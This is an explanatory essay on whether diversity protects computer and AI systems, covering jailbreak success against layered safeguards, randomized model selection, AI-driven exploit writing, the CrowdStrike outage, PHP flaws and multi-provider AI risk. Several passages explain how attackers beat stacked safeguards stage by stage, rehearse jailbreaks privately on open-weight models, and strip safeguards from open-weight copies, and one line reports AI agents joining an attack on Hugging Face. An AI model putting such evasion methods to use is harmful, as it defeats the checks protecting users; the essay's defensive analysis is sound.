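In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards around an older open-weight model. Without any safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. Five of the safeguards made no measurable difference on their own, and a sixth lowered the rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate AI model that screens requests and answers, lowered it to 3%, so nearly all of the stack's protection came from one layer.

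A second kind of attacker got past even that layer 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search budget. A safeguard's measured strength depends on the attacker used to test it, so a buyer who sees only the 3% figure would overestimate *c*.

The same harmful requests tended to get past different safeguards. But they also tended to succeed in repeated attacks on the model with no safeguard, and no pair of safeguards had measurably more successful requests in common than two of those unprotected runs did. Some requests were easier to get answered, so the study cannot show that the safeguards share blind spots of their own.

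Layers of safeguards may protect more when they work in different ways. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) calculated that two AI judges screening an agent's actions were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while one judge plus a set of fixed rules was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in that test, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

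Buying layers from different companies does not guarantee that they differ, because, as Ghanem warned, the companies may use the same base model.

### Changing which model answers

A defender can also keep switching models, so that the attacker doesn't know which one will answer. The 2024 survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes a version that picks one of several language models at random for each request.

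Choosing a model at random for each request helps less as the attacker gets more tries. If an attack works on one model out of four, a single try succeeds 25% of the time. This meaningfully reduces the risk from an instruction hidden in a web page that an agent reads once. But someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot can send it again, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 94%. With unlimited tries, the attacker will eventually reach the weakest model in the set.

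Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that early tests of random selection were too favourable. Earlier researchers had reported that choosing at random between two image-recognition networks improved accuracy under attack by about 15% over one well-trained network. But their test had in effect attacked an average of the two networks, and an image that fools the average may fool neither network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for the actual pair, it was less accurate under attack than the single network.

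*Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a system that, after a set number of queries, replaces its whole pool of models with new ones prepared in advance. The reasoning is that a successful attack on a fixed model keeps working indefinitely. In the cost model, replacement divides the targets by time instead of by brand. With 25 equal periods, an attack that works in only one of them earns 4, which is less than *c* if *c* is 5. If *c* falls to 0.5, the defender needs more than 200 periods. Replacing the models achieves nothing if the old attack also works on the new ones.

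Keeping the same model and varying the prompt around it takes fewer resources. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that randomly varies how a program combines its own instructions with outside text. The paper reports that this blocked over 98% of attacks. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later tested had similarly good results at first, so the figure is best read as an upper limit until determined attackers have tried to break this defence too.

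### Mixing, stacking and an attacker who plans

In the experiments on bacteria, giving every host two resistance genes worked better than mixing hosts that had one gene each. A single AI system with several different kinds of safeguards resembles a host with two genes, while a group of companies that each use a different AI model resembles the mixed hosts.

The comparison partly holds, because AI products with a single safeguard can be a stepping stone for attackers, as bacteria with a single resistance gene were for viruses. Attackers profit from each product they break and can use what they learn on the next. If a company uses the same safeguard alone in a cheap product and as one layer of an expensive one, attackers can learn to beat it in the cheap product first.

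Stacking resistance genes worked so well against viruses because a virus that had escaped only one gene gained nothing from it on a host that carried several. A human attacker, or an AI agent working for one, does not need a reward at every step and can beat one safeguard, save the result and spend weeks on the next.

Suppose two independent safeguards each let through one attempt in 1,000. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt beat both will need about a million attempts. One who can see which safeguard stopped an attempt can work on them separately. If the two solutions can be combined, this takes only about 2,000 attempts in all, because the difficulties add instead of multiplying. Randomizing memory addresses has the same weakness when a program reveals whether part of a guessed address was right.

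| What the attacker learns | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the whole attempt worked | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
| Which safeguard stopped it | 2,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |

A stack therefore protects better if all its refusals look the same to an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study that defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. They also point out that inputs that pass every layer can be much rarer than testing each layer separately would indicate, because a change that gets past one layer may set off another. The true difficulty is probably between the table's two rows.

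Attackers can also practise where the defender can't see them. *AnchorRep* (2026) considers an attacker who prepares a prompt on any public open-weight model, then uses it on a different model that they never queried while preparing. A virus can't do this because it can adapt to a host only by infecting hosts. Private practice is less useful if the attack transfers poorly or if the system includes a layer that nobody outside the company can copy.

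Versatility also often makes a pathogen less fit, which in some models of mixed crops helped to hold back super-races, the strains that can infect every variety in the mix. An attacker loses almost nothing by keeping ten jailbreaks. A resistant rice plant also helps to shield its neighbours, but a company that resists an attack does nothing to shield other companies unless the attack spreads from system to system by itself.

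Mixing therefore protects AI systems less than it protects crops, and with stacking, the odds against an attacker are no longer enormous, as they were against a virus. Both can still make the attacker do more work, so it matters a great deal how much more.

### What AI does to the price of an attack

An attacker has to find a flaw in the software, write an exploit for it, and check that the exploit works on real targets. AI has made all three tasks easier, but not equally.

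*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that combined several Linux flaws to take over a machine. Epoch AI merged about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

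Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was then giving selected organisations up to $100 million of free use of the model to secure their software, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. Epoch AI also reports that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

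According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the new model Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This range matters more for diversity than the model's lead over the trend, because it means that choosing one major operating system or browser over another gives little protection against an attacker with a model like this. Running obscure software may still help if few attackers think it worth their time.

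The price of attacks could fall quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether that was a single jump.

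If each doubling of ability halved the cost of an attack, which it may not, *c* would fall from 5 to 0.5 in about 27 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. Defenders who relied on variety alone would then need ten times as many groups.

Human labour may set a lower limit on *c*. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that results depended on how well people could direct these models and check their work. If skilled people account for 1 of the original 5 and AI reduces the rest to zero, *c* stops falling at 1, and 100 groups are enough to make the attacker break even. That limit may not last, since by July hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

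Attacks that require few resources also matter more when more people can carry them out. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

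Most of this evidence is about software exploits. Figures for attacks on the AI models themselves are scarcer, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* offers a small example of the cost model. The attempt to prepare its prompt for Grok 4.6 ended because adding one more model was too expensive for that attacker.

### Cheap repair and cheap rewriting

On a pessimistic reading of these trends, being unusual will no longer protect against attack. In the illustration, a company whose software accounts for 1% of the total value is worth 1 to an attacker, so attacking it is unprofitable when an attack costs 5 but becomes profitable when the cost falls to 0.5.

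The optimistic reading is that AI makes repair cheaper too. If defenders fix a flaw after an attack has reached only a share *s* of its targets, the attack pays only if

*sV* / *k* > *c*

Repair that limits each attack to a tenth of its targets exactly offsets a tenfold fall in the price of attacks.

| Cost of an attack | Share of targets reached before repair | Groups at which the attacker breaks even |
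|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20 |
| 5 | 10% | 2 |

There is good evidence that AI can repair software cheaply. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the competing systems had to work without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

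The curl result is also encouraging, because a much stronger model found almost nothing new after other tools had checked the code. If the same is true of other programs, defenders who search first could find and fix most flaws before attackers find them. But few programs are checked as thoroughly as curl.

A patch also doesn't protect a machine until the owner installs it, and many owners can't do that right away. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos become widely available, people will have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. It is clearer that AI has sped up writing patches than that it has sped up installing them on millions of machines.

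A company could also increase *k* by having AI write many versions of the same program so that an exploit for one fails on the others. However, the repeat of the 1986 experiment using coding agents produced 16 programs with identical failures, so the number of versions can greatly overstate the number of distinct attacks needed.

Attackers can also use AI to adapt an exploit from one version to the next, which may cost much less than writing the first. Suppose the first exploit costs 0.5 and each adaptation costs 0.1. With 200 versions, the attacker pays 0.5 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.4, to collect 100. The defender would need nearly 1,000 versions to make the attack unprofitable, compared with 200 if every version needed a fresh exploit. The defender's protection therefore depends on how much each new attack costs an attacker who has learned from the earlier ones.

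AI models may be harder to repair than software. A software patch can remove a flaw completely, but training a model to refuse known jailbreaks may leave it open to others that work in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, three of which trained models on examples of attacks, and none of the 12 withstood strong attackers who adapted to them. Developers can still add or retrain safeguards outside the model, but the DARPA figures do not show how quickly or cheaply that would restore protection.

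## What diversity costs and when it pays

Running several different systems makes an attacker work harder, but the defender has to buy, learn and repair all of them. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance, stressed this burden in a 2010 essay that questioned his earlier emphasis. The essay was half of an exchange with Marcus Ranum, who had criticized the report when it came out.

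### Schneier and Ranum in 2010

Schneier still thought monocultures were dangerous, but he now thought the world's computers were less uniform than a field of potatoes. The Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, which he attributed to antivirus software, closed-off networks and other local differences. Storm is a poor example, though. It spread mainly by tricking people into opening emails, so many computers were not infected because their owners ignored the message.

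His stronger objection was that a company running half its machines on Windows and half on Linux would need more money and expertise, though not twice as much, because some skills carry over. He thought one operating system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people who knew each less well.

Others had made this point earlier. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) doubted that a company's staff could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each. In *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?*, O'Grady (2003) pointed out that a company that adds a second operating system has to watch for flaws in both systems. He accepted that mixing systems might make a rare, all-encompassing disaster less likely, but thought that patches and firewalls could reduce that risk too.

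Schneier argued that two systems are little better than one, giving the example of South American potatoes, which are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties. He also argued that a varied network is less secure, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part and an attacker can choose which part to attack.

Ranum went further in a 2005 mailing-list message, calling the whole concept of software monoculture "ridiculous" and saying that administration costs "go off the chart" as systems become more varied. According to a summary by Securosis, a security research firm, he argued in 2010 that owners install patches at different times, many systems are only loosely connected, and comparisons with living things are poor.

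Securosis agreed with Ranum's conclusion but thought these reasons were shaky. In its view, the internet had survived years of constant break-ins because companies were good at restoring machines from backups. It also expected software from many small vendors to have the same kinds of flaws, so attackers would need more time but would still get in. Backups are an alternative to diversity when an attack destroys data or stops work, but they don't help a company whose data a thief has copied.

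Ranum's point about patches has weakened since 2010. An owner who delays an update stays open to attack for longer, but can avoid a faulty update. Automatic updates remove the accidental variety that comes from owners updating at different times. Companies that use a hosted AI model may have even less variety, because the developer can change the model for all of them at once.

### Losing one system or losing both

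Schneier's claim about the weakest part holds when breaking into any one system is enough to cause the harm, but not when the attacker must break into all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of two systems. If the systems are identical, the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into both and otherwise breaks into neither. If they are different and fail independently, the chance of breaking into at least one rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²), but the chance of breaking into both falls to 1% (0.1²).

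| What the attacker needs | Two identical systems | Two different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | 10% | 19% |
| Both | 10% | 1% |

Diversity therefore helps when the surviving system can carry on the work, and does harm when any break-in is enough.

The two chances add up to 20% in both columns. As long as each system falls 10% of the time, lowering the chance of losing both by one percentage point raises the chance of losing at least one by the same amount. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each loss does. Let *A* be the harm from losing one system, and *B* the extra harm from losing the other as well. The expected loss is 0.10*A* + 0.10*B* with identical systems and 0.19*A* + 0.01*B* with different ones, so diversity saves

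0.09 × (*B* − *A*)

If both systems hold the same secret file, *B* is zero, and diversity nearly doubles the expected loss. If the systems belong to two unrelated customers who would each lose the same amount, *A* equals *B*, and diversity makes no difference on average. Suppose instead that a company loses $200,000 when one system goes down, because the other can take over most of the work, and a further $4.8 million when both do. Diversity then saves an average of $414,000 a year, so it pays if the second kind of system adds less than that to the company's yearly costs.

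Honeybees seem to have evolved a similar trade-off. A queen mates with about 12 males, and the colony can lose her on her mating flights. Dan Geer's *The Evolution of Security*, in ACM Queue, describes an experiment in which disease infected colonies with many fathers as often as colonies with one. More workers survived in the colonies with many fathers, and the share that survived varied less. A colony can carry on without some of its workers, so it benefits from diversity even when it doesn't prevent infection.

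The same arithmetic can test Schneier's point about cost. Suppose staff who look after two kinds of system do it less well, and each system's risk rises from 10% to 15%. The chance of losing at least one rises to 28%, but the chance of losing both is only 2.3%. Each system's risk would have to reach about 32% before losing both was as likely as it is with a well-kept identical pair. If the systems share some weaknesses, so that their failures have a correlation of 0.3, that threshold falls to 22%. Poorer care is therefore a strong objection to diversity where a single break-in is enough to cause the harm, but a much weaker one where one surviving system can do the work.

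Two systems can also be a lot better than one. In this example, adding a second kind of system cuts the risk of losing everything from 10% to 1%, and adding a third would cut it by less than one more percentage point. Schneier's view is more accurate for an attacker who is determined to bring down both systems and can obtain two exploits.

These benefits depend on each system being able to do the other's job. But many organisations run different products in a chain, where each does a separate part of the work. An airline that needs both its check-in system and its crew-scheduling system to fly has to stop when either fails. In the example, running both systems on the same software would reduce the airline's risk of stopping from 19% to 10%. Rich (2010) described the general trade-off in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*: diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely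 but gives attackers more places to try.

### Who escaped the CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident, so no attacker was looking for the weakest part. The faulty update was a file that listed suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's security program to detect. An error in the file made the program read memory it should not have read. Because the program runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

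Macs and Linux machines kept working even if they ran CrowdStrike's product, because the file was only for Windows. Windows machines with another company's security product never received it. Neither did machines that were switched off or offline during the roughly 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file. A different operating system, security product or update time was therefore enough to protect a machine on its own.

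Varying the update time is by far the cheapest of these, because nobody has to buy or learn a second product. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited to see whether they crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. The company said afterwards that it would release such files in stages. The drawback is that machines updated last wait longer for protection against the new attacks these files are meant to catch.

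A hospital that used two security products, each on half of its computers, would have kept half of them running. It would also have paid for two licences, trained its staff on two products, and trusted two companies with deep access to its machines. Either company could send out a faulty update or be hacked. Whether using two products is worthwhile depends on how well the hospital can work with half its computers, which is the difference between *A* and *B* again.

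The outage also showed that a supplier can repair every machine at once only if the machines can still receive the repair. Many crashed as they started up, before they could download a corrected file, so staff had to go to each one and delete the faulty file by hand.

### What PHP's popularity did in October 2026

The PHP flaws show more clearly what uniformity gives attackers and defenders. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress and Drupal. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, quotes researchers at the security company Wiz saying the flaws affected 70% of the internet. That figure is an upper limit on the danger, because an exploit that worked on one server often failed on another with a different version or setup.

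The same popularity made repair efficient. One group of maintainers fixed the flaws for everybody, and the announcement set off mass patching worldwide, according to Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026). Even so, the maintainers had to release the fix for four versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes owners who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it was installed. Local differences between machines, which Ranum had seen as a protection against attack, slowed the defenders here.

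Accounts differ on how well the maintainers kept the flaws secret while large hosting companies installed the fix. Whittaker judged that the secret had largely held. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that details leaked, which forced an early release and led some owners to take their sites offline as a precaution. Both accounts can be true, since the flaws stayed secret for months before the leak.

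By October 26, five days after the release, nobody had reported mass exploitation. But in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, published that day, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency patch. On November 4, Ferreira (2026) wrote in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* of an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The episode shows that a uniform system can distribute a fix quickly, but without a reliable count of victims, it does not show how much damage the fix prevented.

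The advice to standardize on one product and guard it well works only if someone pays for the protection. A single company that standardizes can spend the money it saves on protecting that product. When millions of unrelated owners happen to choose the same free software, good protection costs less per user, but each owner can leave that cost to the others. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, is short of money. Bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and large technology companies that rely on PHP don't pay their share.

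### Using more than one AI provider

Companies that depend on AI face a similar decision about whether to have a second supplier. *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, a TechRadar opinion article by Ben Lipczynski of the software-support company Origina, gives a recent reason to have one. Some organisations lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models almost overnight because of a decision they had no control over. Better security would not have helped, because no attacker was involved.

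Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for only about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud company they both use, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The second provider still removes nearly 90% of the downtime, but the remaining downtime is more than ten times as long as it would be if the outages were independent.

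The risk that AI systems will fail together is a main concern of *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on November 23, 2026. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September. They distinguish concentration from correlation (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules.

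A second provider can help with concentration, as long as it doesn't rely on the same infrastructure. It helps much less with correlation, partly because wrong answers are harder to notice than outages. If two models approve the same bad loans, both services keep running and nothing prompts the company to switch.

Joint failures particularly worry insurers. They may bring no more claims on average than independent failures, but an insurer could go bankrupt if all its customers claim in the same year. Zurich therefore suggests that governments may need to share the largest losses, as some already do for terrorism and natural disasters.

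The evidence for such failures in AI is still thin. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study identifies possible weaknesses but does not measure how often systems fail together or what that costs. Most of the people interviewed also work for a company that sells protection against such losses. But OSFI, the Canadian banking regulator, also warns that Canada's financial companies rely on a small group of AI developers, cloud services and hardware suppliers, and that models trained on similar data are more likely to fail together.

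A company that uses several providers has to test its instructions and safeguards on every model, because wording that works on one may fail on another, and it has to repeat the tests whenever a provider updates its model. If it has 500 test cases and each model changes four times a year, one model requires 2,000 tests a year and three require 6,000. The company must also test switching between models. A standby model unused for months may return answers in a form the rest of the software can't read, and the company may discover this only during an outage. Zurich advises companies to map what their suppliers depend on and to test in advance whether they can switch to an alternative or work without AI.

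A second provider may also see confidential data. How much it sees depends on how the company divides the work.

| Arrangement | If one provider has an outage | If one provider leaks data |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | The service stops | All requests leak |
| Each request goes to one of two providers | Half the requests fail until the company redirects them | Half the requests leak |
| Every request goes to both providers | The service continues | All requests leak |
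| A second provider on standby | The service continues after a switch | All requests leak if it is the main provider, few if it is the standby |

Sending every request to both providers gives the quickest recovery and lets the company compare answers, but it doubles the company's bill and nearly doubles the chance that somebody steals all its data. Keeping the second provider on standby avoids most of the added cost and risk, which suits a company that mainly fears outages. A standby doesn't check the main model's answers, so a company more worried about mistakes has a reason to send requests to both providers, at least for its most important decisions.

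### The case for many models

Governments influence how many companies can build leading AI models, through competition law, safety rules and access to computing power. No country has tried both favoring many developers and favoring few under comparable conditions, so the arguments rest mostly on reasoning from cases like those above.

The best argument for having many independent developers is that they protect society against a flaw nobody knows about. Tests can only look for problems somebody has thought of. If hospitals, banks and software companies all relied on one model, and it had a dangerous tendency its developer had missed, they would all have the same problem at once and no other model to compare it with. With several independent models, some services would keep working, and disagreements between models could alert people that something was wrong.

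Geer argues in his *ACM Queue* essay that identical systems need perfect defences, because otherwise "they all die together". Varied systems can each have faults, because some will survive whatever defeats the others. This is a strong argument for diversity in AI, since no developer knows how to make a model without faults.

Diversity among models is worth the expense only if they don't all fail in the same way. Ten developers who train on much the same web pages, copy the same teacher model and rent computers from the same cloud company may each pay to build a model and still end up with the same weaknesses. A policy of encouraging many models would therefore have to encourage different ways of building them, which is harder than counting companies.

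### The case for few models, guarded well

The opposing policy, which Schneier took from Twain, is to put all the eggs in one basket and watch that basket. Geer, too, granted that identical systems are easier to manage. Skilled people are scarce in AI safety, as they are in computer security. A government with 60 expert testers could assign 20 to each of three models, but only two to each of thirty. With three models, it could also fix a newly discovered problem by contacting only three companies.

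Misuse is the strongest reason to have few models, because breaking one is enough, so *B* is zero. Suppose someone who wants help with a weapon has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards of any given model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model fails is 14% with three models and 79% with thirty. To bring the risk back down to 14%, each of the thirty developers would have to cut the chance for its model to 0.5%, with fewer experts to do the work.

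The difference is smaller than those figures suggest if the same jailbreak tends to work on many models, because each additional model then adds less to the total risk. Shared weaknesses reduce both the protection that having many models provides and the extra opportunities for misuse that it creates.

In another respect the figures overstate the benefits of variety, because they assume that every developer is equally careful. In practice, someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so one careless company can undo much of the others' work. The damage depends on what that company's model can do, since a weak model without safeguards may offer little more help than a public library. A capable open-weight model is a more serious problem, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies and the developer can't recall those copies.

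Relying on a few models fails if nobody guards them properly. PHP was widely used, but its users left it underfunded. Leading AI companies have far larger budgets but also have commercial reasons to release models quickly, and a company with few rivals has less to fear from disappointed customers. OSFI points out that most AI providers are outside financial regulation, so banks and their supervisors have little information about how likely a failure is. With only a few providers, one mistake or one decision to withdraw a model would also affect a large share of users.

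A government could try to combine the two policies by closely guarding the few models that can help with the worst attacks and encouraging variety among the less powerful models that run everyday services. Each policy would then apply to the kind of harm it handles best. But dangerous and useful abilities often come together. A model that can find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can usually find flaws for an attacker too, so restricting it also takes a tool away from defenders.
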